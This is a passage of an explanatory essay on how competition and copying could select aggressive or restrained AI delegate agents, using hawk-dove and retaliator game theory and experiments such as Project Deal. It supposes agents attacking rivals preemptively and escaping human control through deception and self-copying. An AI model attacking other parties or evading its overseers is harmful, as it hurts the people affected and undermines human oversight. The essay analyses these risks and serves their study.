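# Selection for aggression or restraint among competing AI agents

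## What does it mean for competition to select aggressive or restrained agents?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviors spread or die out when the success of each depends on what everyone else is doing. Biologists developed it in the 1970s, largely to explain why animals of the same species fight less savagely than they could. The mathematics does not require genes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that the evolution can be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms over time. The theory applies equally to software that people copy when it does well and discard when it does badly, such as AI agents that deal with one another on behalf of people and firms. If some of these agents are readier than others to fight over money, customers or computing power, competition will make that readiness more or less common, whether or not anybody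 intends it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an early, peaceful case. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, gave each of 69 employees a delegate, an AI agent that acts for one person or organisation in dealings with other agents. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. The delegates then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking their humans for approval. In the run whose trades people actually carried out, the delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees had asked for a pleasant negotiator and others for a hard one. Those who wanted a hard negotiator sold their goods for roughly $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic allowed for that, the effect of aggressive instructions was not statistically significant.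 Aggressive buyers did not pay less either.

The Project Deal market ran for a week, and nobody copied anyone else's delegate. Suppose it had run for a year, and that every month the owners of disappointing delegates borrowed the instructions of successful ones. Suppose the delegates also competed for things they could seize as well as buy, such as time on a shared machine, and could damage each other by locking a rival out or getting its account suspended. Each delegate would then have a disposition, a standing rule for when it attacks, yields or holds back. Preemptive aggression means attacking an agent that has not attacked, either to win the prize or to avoid being struck first. Conditional restraint means not attacking first, but attacking back when attacked. Hard bargaining in Project Deal was neither, since a low offer damages nothing and the other side can decline it. After a year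 of copying, which dispositions would most of the delegates have?

### Copying, modification and elimination

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of process with real language models, though without any fighting. Each run had 20 agents, all built on the same model and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent works under. In each of 25 rounds, every agent earned 100 units for answering an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. In one version of the market, an agent was fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, there was no fine for mistakes, but an agent was charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt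 with some variation, and started a new agent with the rewritten prompt.

When mistakes cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When words cost money, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so these shifts came from changes in the population's membership rather than from any agent learning or scheming.

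When a successful agent is copied, all its traits spread, including any that didn't help it succeed. In eight of the ten runs that charged for words, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The market in those runs put no price on wrong answers. Accuracy collapsed because agents that write less also reason less. Across 1,751 agents, Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between an agent's accuracy and the number of tokens it used. They compare the resulting agents, which were cheap to run but useless, to the selfish AIs that Dan Hendrycks predicted in 2023. Readiness to fight could spread in the same way if it accompanies a trait users pay for, such as persistence, but nobody has shown that it does.

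Modification introduces new dispositions, and it can also push them in a particular direction. Pilgrim and colleagues tested for this with a control in which the program removed two agents each round and copied others, all at random, so that success made no difference. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that a model told only to vary a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate. A model that tended to write milder or fiercer prompts would shift the population's dispositions even without selection, so any experiment on the evolution of aggression needs a control like this one.

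Eliminating agents that fail makes the traits they share less common. Random elimination does not change how common a trait is, on average. Elimination has a large effect on aggression if losing a fight gets an agent removed, because each meeting between two aggressive agents then leaves one fewer of them.

### Who does the selecting

Two kinds of selection can act on delegates. Under market pressure, users, buyers and developers copy, keep or drop agents according to results. For instance, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who imitate the AI assistants of more successful peers. Under survival pressure, conflict itself eliminates losing agents or strips them of resources, regardless of what customers think of them.

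Survival pressure is easiest to see in a game. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a 1984 programming contest in which rival programs share one memory and the last one running wins. A program can kill its opponent by planting an instruction in the opponent's path that crashes it when executed. In each round, the model evolved a new program to beat all the earlier winners. Even here, survival pressure applied only inside the game, because an algorithm that people wrote still chose which programs to keep and vary.

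*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Most market pressure is a loose form of breeding. The difference matters for aggression because under market pressure a person decides which agents are copied, and can drop a delegate that wins its fights but brings in lawsuits. Under survival pressure, no one is in a position to reject an agent that wins.

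How much protection this gives depends on what people notice. In two of its four runs, Anthropic secretly gave about half the participants a weaker model. On average, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, 4.05 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Users can't choose agents based on a difference they don't notice. They may also copy what is popular instead of what works. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) simulates diners who choose among five restaurants based only on how full each one is. If the diners favour crowds more than proportionately, one restaurant comes to dominate, though the model contains no information about the food. A disposition could become standard among delegates in the same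 way, even if it had never outperformed the alternatives.

The line between the two kinds of pressure can also shift. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people judge complex systems by their observed behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. A delegate that attacks once in ten thousand dealings would pass most of them. They add that deception and self-copying could move AI systems from human breeding into uncontrolled evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but complain that no one has made it measurable for regulators.

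### Hawks and doves

The basic model of selection for aggression came from a puzzle about why animals hold back in fights. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz described male cichlid fish that fight in stages, from displays to tail-beating to harmless mouth-pulling, and do not bite a rival's exposed flank. Lorenz thought this restraint existed for the good of the species. By the 1970s biologists had largely given up that kind of explanation. The reason, according to the London Review of Books review of John Maynard Smith's 1982 book on the subject, was that a species in which nobody fought would be better off, but a fighter that appeared in it would win every contest and leave more offspring. Likewise, the fact that everyone would gain if all AI delegates were peaceable is no reason to expect them to be.

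Maynard Smith and George Price modeled the alternative explanation as a game in 1973. Two contestants compete for a prize worth V, and each plays either hawk or dove. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A dove shares the prize but retreats at once if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and the loser's payoff is −C. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves split it.

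| Contest | Payoff to the one named first | V = 2, C = 4 | V = 4, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk against hawk | (V − C)/2 | −1 | 1 |
| Hawk against dove | V | 2 | 4 |
| Dove against hawk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dove against dove | V/2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the harm from losing a fight, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V, and let h be the share of hawks. Contestants meet at random, so a hawk meets another hawk with probability h and a dove with probability 1 − h. Its average payoff is h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V. A dove gets nothing against hawks and V/2 against other doves, so its average payoff is (1 − h)V/2. The hawk's average minus the dove's is (V − Ch)/2. Hawks therefore do better than doves when h is below V/C and worse when h is above it, so the population settles where the share of hawks is V/C.

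With V = 2 and C = 4, half the population are hawks. A hawk then averages ½(−1) + ½(2) = 0.5 and a dove averages ½(0) + ½(1) = 0.5, so neither would gain by switching. In a population of only doves, everyone would get 1. The other half unit is lost to fighting. A quarter of all meetings are between two hawks, and each of those destroys 4 units, so the average loss is 1 unit per meeting, or half a unit per participant.

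Making fights more destructive reduces this waste. Raising C from 4 to 20 lowers the share of hawks to 10% and raises the average payoff, (V/2)(1 − V/C), from 0.5 to 0.9. Each fight does more damage, but fights become rare enough that everyone is better off. Protecting delegates from the consequences of losing would have the opposite effect, as long as C still exceeds V.

### When the prize is worth more than the fight

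When V exceeds C, hawks and doves cannot stably coexist, because a hawk does better than a dove against either type. With V = 4 and C = 2, a hawk gets 1 against a hawk, where a dove would get 0, and 4 against a dove, where a dove would get 2. The share of hawks therefore rises until no doves remain. Each agent then gets 1, half of what it would get in a population of doves.

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses between cooperating and defecting. The highest payoff comes from defecting against a cooperator (here 4), followed by mutual cooperation (2), mutual defection (1), and cooperating with a defector (0). For repeated play, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that two players must do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Hawk-dove narrowly fails this condition because alternating between 4 and 0 gives each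 player an average of 2, the same as sharing.

So whether selection leaves any room for unconditional restraint depends on how V compares with C. For animals, C is usually larger, because a serious wound does more harm than losing a meal or a night's territory. For software, it is much less obvious which is larger, and the answer can change with a design decision about how easily an owner can replace a beaten agent.

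V and C have to be on the same scale, which is difficult when the prize is money and the cost is injury or death. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) argued that evolutionary models avoid this difficulty in principle, because they can measure every outcome by its contribution to reproduction. For delegates, the equivalent measure is the number of copies. Payoff is what an agent gains or loses in a contest, and fitness is how much that result makes its disposition more common. A won contract and a suspended account are therefore both measured by how much they change the number of future agents with the same disposition. Payoff and fitness are closely linked under survival pressure, but under market pressure the link depends on users' judgement and can be weak.

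### Stability

A resting point is of interest only if the population stays there when something new turns up. Maynard Smith and Price gave biology the standard test. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Write π(x | y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. Then σ is an ESS if, for every other strategy μ,

1. π(σ | σ) ≥ π(μ | σ), and
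2. if π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ), then π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

The conditions come in this order because newcomers are rare. A newcomer almost always meets incumbents, so its results against them matter first. Meetings between newcomers matter only if a newcomer does exactly as well against incumbents as incumbents do against each other. In that case, the incumbent must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

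With V = 2 and C = 4, dove fails the first condition because a hawk among doves gets 2 while a dove gets 1. Hawk also fails it, because a dove among hawks gets 0 while a hawk gets −1. Against a strategy that randomly plays hawk half the time, every strategy gets 0.5, so the first condition holds as a tie and the second decides whether the randomiser is stable. Against a pure hawk, the randomiser gets −0.5 and another hawk gets −1. Against a pure dove, the randomiser gets 1.5 and another dove gets 1. In general, if the incumbent plays hawk with probability V/C and a newcomer does so with probability q, the incumbent's advantage in the second condition is (C/2)(V/C − q)², which is positive unless q = V/C. Playing hawk with probability V/C is therefore an ESS, and the only one in hawk-dove when C exceeds V.

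Many games have no ESS, and theorists often use a weaker standard. Torstensson, an economist at Lund University, defines a neutrally stable strategy by the same conditions, except that against an alternative that ties with it, the strategy only has to do at least as well as the alternative does against itself. No rare alternative beats a neutrally stable strategy, though some may do equally well and spread by chance. For example, some delegates in a population may carry a rule for a situation that never comes up. The rule doesn't affect anyone's results, so selection neither removes nor preserves it, and over time it may become common or vanish. If the situation then does come up, the population's response depends on how common the rule happens to have become.

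Neither test explains how a strategy became common, as Torstensson also points out. A game can have several stable strategies, and Maynard Smith expected the population's starting mix to determine which one it reaches. A game with three or more strategies may have no stable one, and the population can then cycle among them indefinitely.

Models of the process itself fill part of this gap. The most common is the replicator equation, which describes a very large population in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For hawks this gives

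dh/dt = h × (hawk payoff − average payoff) = h(1 − h)(V − Ch)/2.

The right-hand side is positive when the share of hawks is below V/C and negative when it is above, so a population that starts with any mixture of hawks and doves moves to V/C. How much contests contribute to an agent's fitness affects how fast the population moves, but not where it ends up. In the running example, suppose hawks make up 10% of the population and contest payoffs are added to a baseline fitness that every delegate gets from its other work. One generation raises the hawks' share to about 12.4% if the baseline is 2, and to about 10.7% if it is 10.

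Chance can outweigh payoffs in small populations, so they need a different model. In the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, one member at a time is replaced by a copy of another, and each member's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness. A newcomer with no advantage takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) pits strategies from language models against each other in a population of twelve, where that probability is 1/12. Without new variants, the process always ends with every member alike, even where the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture. A single run in which aggressive agents took over a small population is therefore weak evidence that aggression was advantageous.

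### Half hawks, or agents that are hawks half the time

A hawk share of one half can mean that half the delegates always attack and the other half never do, which biologists call a polymorphic population. It can also mean that all the delegates are identical and each attacks at random in half of its contests. Maynard Smith noted in 1974 that either population would count as stable. The replicator equation for hawks and doves does not distinguish between them, since it tracks only how often attacks occur.

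The difference matters to anyone trying to police delegates. In the polymorphic population, an auditor can find and ban the attackers, although a new hawk could then exploit the remaining doves. In the uniform population, every delegate attacks half the time, so there is no separate group of attackers to ban, and testing a delegate once reveals little about it. The uniform case is quite plausible for language models, because they normally produce their output by random sampling, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation.

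Simulations in 1998 contradicted an old argument that chance fluctuations in a finite population should favour the uniform outcome, with near certainty once the population is large. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) explained why in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*. They modelled a population of pure hawks, pure doves and randomisers who play the stable mixture, with C = 2V as in the running example. Selection quickly brings the overall rate of attack to one half. Every type then earns the same, so selection has almost nothing to act on, and the population drifts along a line of states that differ only in how many randomisers they contain. Each time chance moves the population off the line, selection returns it to a point with, on average, slightly more randomisers.

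That pull is real but weak. In a large population, the chance that the randomisers take over depends on the starting shares but not on the population's size. If each of the three types starts with a third of the population, the formula of Nunn and colleagues puts that chance at about 51%, compared with 33% if luck alone decided the outcome. In the other 49% of cases, the randomisers die out and leave a mixture of pure hawks and pure doves, which persists for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

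Over a longer period, the outcome depends on occasional newcomers. A single randomiser that appears among pure hawks and doves has a small but real chance of taking over, whereas a few pure hawks and doves that appear among randomisers have almost none. If those three types were the only ones possible, Nunn and colleagues would expect the randomisers to prevail. But agents can attack with any probability, and the strength of selection then depends on which types are already present. When they all attack less often than the stable rate, selection pushes newcomers strongly towards that rate, and more strongly in larger populations. When an established group of pure hawks is present, selection on the other types is very weak and no longer strengthens with population size, so noise can keep very different types side by side for a long time. A market that already contains one popular, always-aggressive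 product could therefore stay split between aggressive and mild delegates instead of converging on a single moderate one.

### What the model leaves out

Hawks and doves don't know what type of opponent they face until the contest begins, so a reputation can neither deter rivals nor invite exploitation. Real delegates may be able to look up a rival's record or recognise which company's model it runs on. Hawks and doves also don't remember earlier contests. Maynard Smith listed previous experience with the same opponent among the most important complications he had ignored in 1974, and delegates for large firms will meet the same counterparts thousands of times.

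The payoffs also give no advantage to the side that attacks first. Two hawks are equally likely to win whichever one starts the fight, so the only reason to attack is to win the prize. Between software agents, a first attack might disable its target before it can respond. In that case, an agent would also have reason to attack for fear of being disabled first.

The omission that changes the most is conditional behaviour. Maynard Smith showed how much it can matter with contests that go to whoever persists longer. If the contestants can both see some difference between them, such as which of them arrived first, a rule that awards the prize by that difference can be stable even when it has no bearing on who would win a fight. The same is true of hawk-dove. Let every delegate fight for what it already holds and yield what another holds, and let each be the holder half the time. With V = 2 and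 C = 4, holders get 2 and newcomers get 0, for an average of 1, as much as in a population of doves. An unconditional hawk in this population gets 2 as holder and −1 as newcomer, an average of 0.5. An unconditional dove gets 1 and 0, and also averages 0.5. Neither can invade, and nobody ever fights. (The reverse convention, under which holders give way to newcomers, passes the same test.)

A convention of this sort needs a difference that both sides can see and agree on, and two delegates that reach an unclaimed resource at the same moment may not have one. They can always observe, however, whether the other side has attacked. Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 computer simulation appeared to favour a disposition that responds only to this.

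## Can agents that hold back but hit back take over?

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) reported a computer simulation of animals whose weapons can seriously injure a rival. The hawk-dove game is a later simplification of this model. Maynard Smith and Price singled out a strategy they called Retaliator, which never attacked first but hit back when attacked. It is the simplest form of conditional restraint. Its success suggested that selection among individuals could produce limited fighting.

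The idea seems to have come from the Cold War. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, connect it with theorists such as Thomas Schelling, who studied how the threat of retaliation could keep two hostile nations from escalating to war. Price knew this literature well and had a contract to write a book about the Cold War, but he never finished it.

### The 1973 simulation

Two contestants take turns. On each move a contestant can use conventional tactics (C), such as wrestling or a threat display, or dangerous tactics (D), such as biting, or it can retreat and lose. Each D has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who then has to retreat. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

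- Mouse never plays D, and retreats at once if its opponent does.
- Hawk always plays D, until a serious injury or the opponent's retreat ends the contest.
- Bully opens with D and plays D against C. It answers D with C, and retreats if the opponent plays D a second time.
- Retaliator plays C for as long as its opponent does, and answers D with D.
- Prober-Retaliator is a Retaliator that occasionally tries its luck. On 5% of the moves where a Retaliator would open with C or answer C with C, it plays D. If the opponent hits back, it returns to C. If the opponent doesn't, it keeps attacking.

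When neither side attacks, the contest ends after a set number of moves. The contestants fight equally well and remember nothing of earlier contests.

A win is worth +60 and a serious injury −100. Each D that lands without serious injury is a scratch, worth −2. An uninjured contestant also gets up to 20 points for the time and energy it saves when a contest is short. Retreating unhurt costs nothing in itself. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings, with these average payoffs:

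| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Retaliator | against Mouse | against Bully | against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | −18.1 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.9 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 11.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 26.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 21.9 |

Each column shows how the five strategies do in a population made up almost entirely of one of them. In the Hawk column, a Hawk wins about half its fights and is seriously injured in the other half, so it averages roughly (60 − 100)/2 = −20. A Mouse never wins, but it runs away unhurt and collects nearly the full bonus for saving time, so it averages 19.5. A Bully averages 4.9. Both do better than the Hawks, so a population of Hawks does not last.

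Against a Retaliator, a Hawk averages −18.1 because the Retaliator fights back as hard as another Hawk would. A Bully averages 11.9 because it backs down and rarely wins. A Prober-Retaliator averages 26.9 because its probes start fights without revealing an opponent it can exploit. Another Retaliator averages 29.0, and no other strategy does better.

None of the other three columns passes the same test. Hawks and Bullies both get 80.0 among Mice, Hawks get 74.6 among Bullies, and a Retaliator among Prober-Retaliators gets 23.1 to their 21.9. That last margin is small, since these are averages over contests with individual payoffs ranging from about −100 to +60, and Maynard Smith and Price described Prober-Retaliator as "almost an ESS". They expected a population to end up mainly as Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators. They also thought the result would hold under moderate changes to the numbers,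 but not under very large ones, such as a 0.90 chance of injury from a single blow or a penalty for retreating unhurt as heavy as the penalty for injury.

### The tie between Mouse and Retaliator

Mouse and Retaliator average 29.0 in all four of their pairings, because neither plays D first and they behave identically until somebody does. Maynard Smith and Price noticed the tie and still called Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy. It meets the rough definition near the start of their article, on which no mutant may do better, but not the formal definition they gave two pages later. Retaliator fails the second condition of that definition because it does no better against a Mouse than another Mouse does. It is therefore only neutrally stable, and selection does nothing to stop Mice from becoming more common by chance.

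Other strategies can invade a population of Retaliators if it contains enough Mice to exploit. Let m be the share of Mice in a population where everyone else is a Retaliator. A Retaliator gets 29.0 whatever m is. A Prober-Retaliator gets 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m), or 26.9 + 29.8m, which is more than 29.0 once m exceeds 2.1/29.8, or about 7%. Maynard Smith and Price reported that Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type above this 7% threshold. The same calculation shows that Bullies can invade once Mice exceed about 25% of the population, and Hawks once they exceed about 48%.

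Drift tends to correct itself in this game because Prober-Retaliators are the first to benefit from it. Once they are common, a Mouse does worse against them (17.2) than a Retaliator does (23.1), so the Mice decline. When Mice fall below about 4% of a population otherwise made up of Prober-Retaliators, Retaliators again do better than Prober-Retaliators, and the population returns to roughly its starting point.

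The correction fails if selection can't remove the Mice. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that a real population always contains young, old, sick and injured animals that play Mouse for non-genetic reasons. Similarly, some AI delegates could play Mouse because their owners forbid them to hit back or never gave them the means. If such agents stayed above 7% of the population, the typical delegate would be a prober and would keep attacking first from time to time.

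The table also shows that hitting back scores higher than running away when the attacker gives up, but lower when the attacker keeps fighting. A Retaliator averages 57.1 against a Bully, which gives up, and −22.3 against a Hawk, which doesn't. A Mouse, which runs away, averages 19.5 against either.

### Hawks, doves and retaliators

A smaller game isolates the expensive case. It adds retaliators to the hawks and doves of the previous section. A retaliator treats a dove or another retaliator as a dove would and fights a hawk as another hawk would. (It is a close relative of tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the opponent's last move, and language models write strategies that resemble it.) With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs are:

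| Payoff to | against hawk | against dove | against retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 | (V − C)/2 = −1 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 | V/2 = 1 |
| Retaliator | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V/2 = 1 | V/2 = 1 |

Let h, d and k be the shares of hawks, doves and retaliators. Averaging each row over these shares and subtracting gives two differences that determine everything else:

- dove's payoff minus retaliator's = h(C − V)/2, which here is h;
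- retaliator's payoff minus hawk's = (Ck − Vd)/2, which here is 2k − d.

When there are no hawks, the first difference is zero, so doves and retaliators can coexist in any proportion, and the proportion drifts. The second difference shows that hawks do better than retaliators once there are more than two doves for every retaliator. In a population without hawks, this happens when the share of doves exceeds C/(V + C), or two thirds. Drift below that level is safe because a hawk would meet too many opponents that hit back.

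When hawks are present, doves systematically do better than retaliators by h, because a retaliator that punishes a hawk by fighting back loses 1 on average, while a dove that runs away loses nothing. Both benefit equally when hawks become rarer. Retaliators therefore protect doves but take the losses themselves, so every attack by hawks, even one that fails, slightly raises the ratio of doves to retaliators.

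This erosion is slow at first. Suppose doves start at 10% of the population and hawks arrive in small groups, each making up 1% of the population and dying out before the next arrives. The replicator equation implies that it takes roughly 280 such groups to bring doves to the two-thirds mark. Only about the last 17 are needed to raise doves from one half to two-thirds, because hawks die out more slowly as retaliators become scarcer.

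Beyond that mark the population moves to half hawks and half doves, as in the game without retaliators, and stays there. Hawks and doves then both average 0.5, while a lone retaliator gets −1 against the hawks and 1 against the doves, for an average of 0. Conditionally restrained agents could therefore move a market out of this state only by arriving in large numbers.

How large can be worked out exactly. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two types grows at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. Write x for the number of hawks per retaliator and y for the number of doves per retaliator. Then x grows at rate k(y − 2) and y at rate kx, so dx/dy = 1 − 2/y along any path the population takes. It follows that x − y + 2 ln y never changes. Since y can only rise while hawks are present, hawks die out if x reaches zero before y reaches 2. This happens when y starts below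 2 and

x < 2 ln(2/y) − 2 + y.

| Doves per retaliator at the start | Largest share of hawks that retaliators can drive out |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 78% |
| 1 to 4 | 66% |
| 1 to 2 | 46% |
| 1 to 1 | 16% |
| 2 to 1 | 0% |

A population that starts with equal numbers of hawks, doves and retaliators ends up half hawks, even though hawks have the lowest payoff at first. Retaliators can overcome a large majority of hawks if there are few doves, the agents that never fight back. So the number of doves can matter more than the number of hawks.

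### Retaliators when V exceeds C

As shown in the previous section, hawks drive out doves completely when V exceeds C. Retaliators, however, spread through a population of hawks if there are no doves to exploit. With V = 4 and C = 2, a hawk gets 1 whether it meets another hawk or a retaliator. A retaliator also gets 1 against a hawk, but two retaliators share the prize and get 2 each.

Retaliators also now do better than doves against hawks. The dove's advantage over the retaliator, h(C − V)/2, becomes −h, because a fight is now worth having at even odds. If the share of doves drifts above C/(V + C), now one third, hawks can invade, but the number of doves per retaliator then falls until retaliators do better than hawks again. In this respect, conditional restraint is more robust when the harm from fighting is small relative to the prize than when it is large, which is the opposite of what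 a model with only hawks and doves would suggest.

Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, found the same pattern in a simplified version of the full five-strategy game. When the prize was worth more than the injury, Retaliator was the only stable outcome. Mice could still drift in, allowing other strategies to return and starting a cycle that ended with Retaliators again. The argument depends on a retaliator doing as well against a hawk as another hawk would. If the side that strikes first has any advantage, the retaliator does worse, and a few retaliators can no longer spread among hawks.

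### Later corrections

Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, still credit the 1973 article with showing that selection on individuals can favour limited conflict. But as early as 1975, J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves published a letter in Nature that, according to Leimar and McNamara, questioned whether the article's claim about Retaliator was numerically correct.

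The mathematician Christopher Zeeman then studied how a population's mix of strategies changes over time, instead of testing uniform populations one by one. In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman (1980) analysed a version of the game with four strategies. He called Retaliator the best strategy but only a "weak attractor", because a tiny change in the payoffs could alter where populations ended up. When he adjusted the payoffs to remove this instability, Retaliator became a proper attractor, meaning that a population near it would return to it. The adjustment also produced a second attractor, a mixture of hawks and bullies, which Zeeman had not expected. He thought it might bear on how pecking orders evolve.

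The averages from 1973 also contain such a mixture, made up of Hawks and Bullies. Each does better than the other when it is rare, and they do equally well at about 58% Hawks, where both average 20.4. A Mouse would get 19.5 in this population, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4. None of them can invade, although the Mouse comes close enough that sampling error could matter. Maynard Smith and Price tested each strategy as the sole incumbent, which can't detect a stable mixture. So the table they used to argue for restraint also supports a population in which every contest involves a D. The Retaliator does badly there partly because it goes back to C as soon as a Bully does, which gives the Bully another chance to attack, whereas a Hawk keeps playing D.

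*Evolutionary games under incompetence* (Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues, 2017) describes the same two outcomes for the three-strategy game as above: a line of dove-retaliator mixtures and a stable population that is half hawks. It calls the game "non-robust". Only the second outcome is evolutionarily stable by the strict definition, so *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* (2022) names the mixture of hawks and doves as the game's evolutionarily stable strategy.

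Kleshnina and colleagues also tested what happens when animals make mistakes. In their example, an animal that means to play Retaliator initially does so only a quarter of the time. It plays Dove half the time and Hawk the other quarter. The other two types also make mistakes. They then reduced all these errors in proportion. While errors are more than two thirds of their original size, a population that intends to play Hawk is stable. Below that level, doves displace retaliators and the stable outcome is a mixture of hawks and doves, even when errors are very small. The line of dove-retaliator mixtures returns only when there are no errors.

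The cost of punishing explains the result for small errors. An accidental attack does what a hawk's attack does, and a population that makes mistakes never runs out of them. Suppose every dove and retaliator attacks by mistake in 1% of its contests, with V = 2 and C = 4. A dove among retaliators then earns about 0.01 more per contest than they do. This kind of noise, in which random errors turn an intended action into its opposite, is hard to avoid in software that samples its output, so selection would slowly favour delegates that don't hit back, up to the point where hawks can invade. (With V greater than C, the same errors would favour the retaliators.)

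### Breaking the tie

Whether Retaliator is fully stable thus depends on payoffs that the basic game sets equal. Suppose that when a dove meets a retaliator, the retaliator gets slightly more than half the prize, perhaps because doves give way a little sooner. With V = 2, the retaliator might get 1.1 and the dove 0.9. A dove among retaliators then gets 0.9, while retaliators get 1 from each other, so selection removes the dove and Retaliator meets the full definition of an ESS. Any advantage is enough, however small, though a tiny one would work slowly and occasional errors could outweigh it. The half-hawk population also remains stable, because a retaliator there would average 0.05 instead of 0, still far below the 0.5 that hawks and doves average.

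Suppose instead that the ability to hit back lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 per contest, whether or not the agent uses it. Retaliators then get 0.9 against each other, while a dove among them gets 1. Doves spread by selection, without luck or hawks, so Retaliator isn't even neutrally stable. This case seems more worrying to me for AI delegates, because a delegate that can retaliate probably needs tools and permissions that its owner would rather not pay for or be liable for, and the expense looks wasteful as long as nobody attacks.

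Retaliators also need a way to divide the prize without fighting. Maynard Smith acknowledged in 1974 that the 1973 conclusion assumed two contestants could do this by conventional tactics alone. They can when a pushing match reveals which deer is stronger. But when the prize goes to whoever waits longer, he showed that the average payoff at the stable mixture of waiting times is zero, because the losses from waiting cancel out the value of the prize. Retaliators that settle their contests this way get 0 from each other instead of V/2. With V = 2 and C = 4, they still resist hawks, who get −1 against them. With V = 4 and C = 2, restraint collapses because a hawk gets 1 against retaliators, more than they get from each other.

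Bullies can also spread when drawn-out contests hurt both sides. Schuster and colleagues considered a prize worth 4 points, an injury that loses 10, and a drawn-out contest that loses the two sides 6 in total. Two retaliators then average −1 each, while a bully that attacks a retaliator and immediately backs down gets 0. The population settles at one third bullies and two thirds retaliators, and unlike a population of only retaliators, this mixture returns after a disturbance. Nobody in it is injured, but more than half of all meetings begin with an attack. Bullies have less opportunity to bluff in this way when delegates can split a prize quickly or follow a convention about who keeps it.

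Leimar and McNamara doubt that retaliation is the main reason animals hold back. They think restraint depends on how much an animal stands to lose by fighting compared with what it could still gain later in life. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because only one can inherit the colony. A queen that retreats has no other chance to reproduce, so her rival's readiness to hit back doesn't deter her. The hawk-dove-retaliator game gives the same result. C measures how much worse it is to lose a fight than to retreat, and for the queens it is close to zero. A hawk among retaliators gets (V − C)/2, which is then almost the same as the V/2 that retaliators get from each other, so the threat of retaliation barely deters it.

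## When does striking first pay?

A retaliator deters attacks only if it can still fight after the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price remarked that raising the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move from 10% to 90% would favour "Pre-emptive Strike" policies and make Hawk an evolutionarily stable strategy. They gave no figures for this variant, but the rules of their game show why the higher injury rate would matter.

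A Hawk facing a Retaliator always makes the first dangerous move, and the two then take turns until one is seriously injured. If each blow injures with probability p, the Hawk wins with probability 1/(2 − p). That is 53% when p is 0.10 and 91% when p is 0.90. With the 1973 payoffs and p at 0.90, the Hawk would average a little over 60 against Retaliators, who still average only 29 against each other.

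For Hawk to be stable, though, the opening blow must also be able to injure agents that run away. The Mouse of 1973 always escaped serious injury, so it would still get nearly 20 in a population of Hawks, while the Hawks would average about −10 against each other. Maynard Smith and Price thought species with such dangerous weapons were probably rare, because kin selection works against traits that harm relatives.

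### A threshold and a tipping point

A small illustrative model shows how often a first strike must succeed to be worthwhile. Let first-strike success, s, be the probability that a first attack disables the target before it can fight back. If it does, the attacker takes the prize, V, and the target's payoff is −C. If it fails, an ordinary fight follows, which each side is equally likely to win. The population contains only retaliators and attackers, and attackers always try to strike first. When two attackers meet, each is equally likely to strike first.

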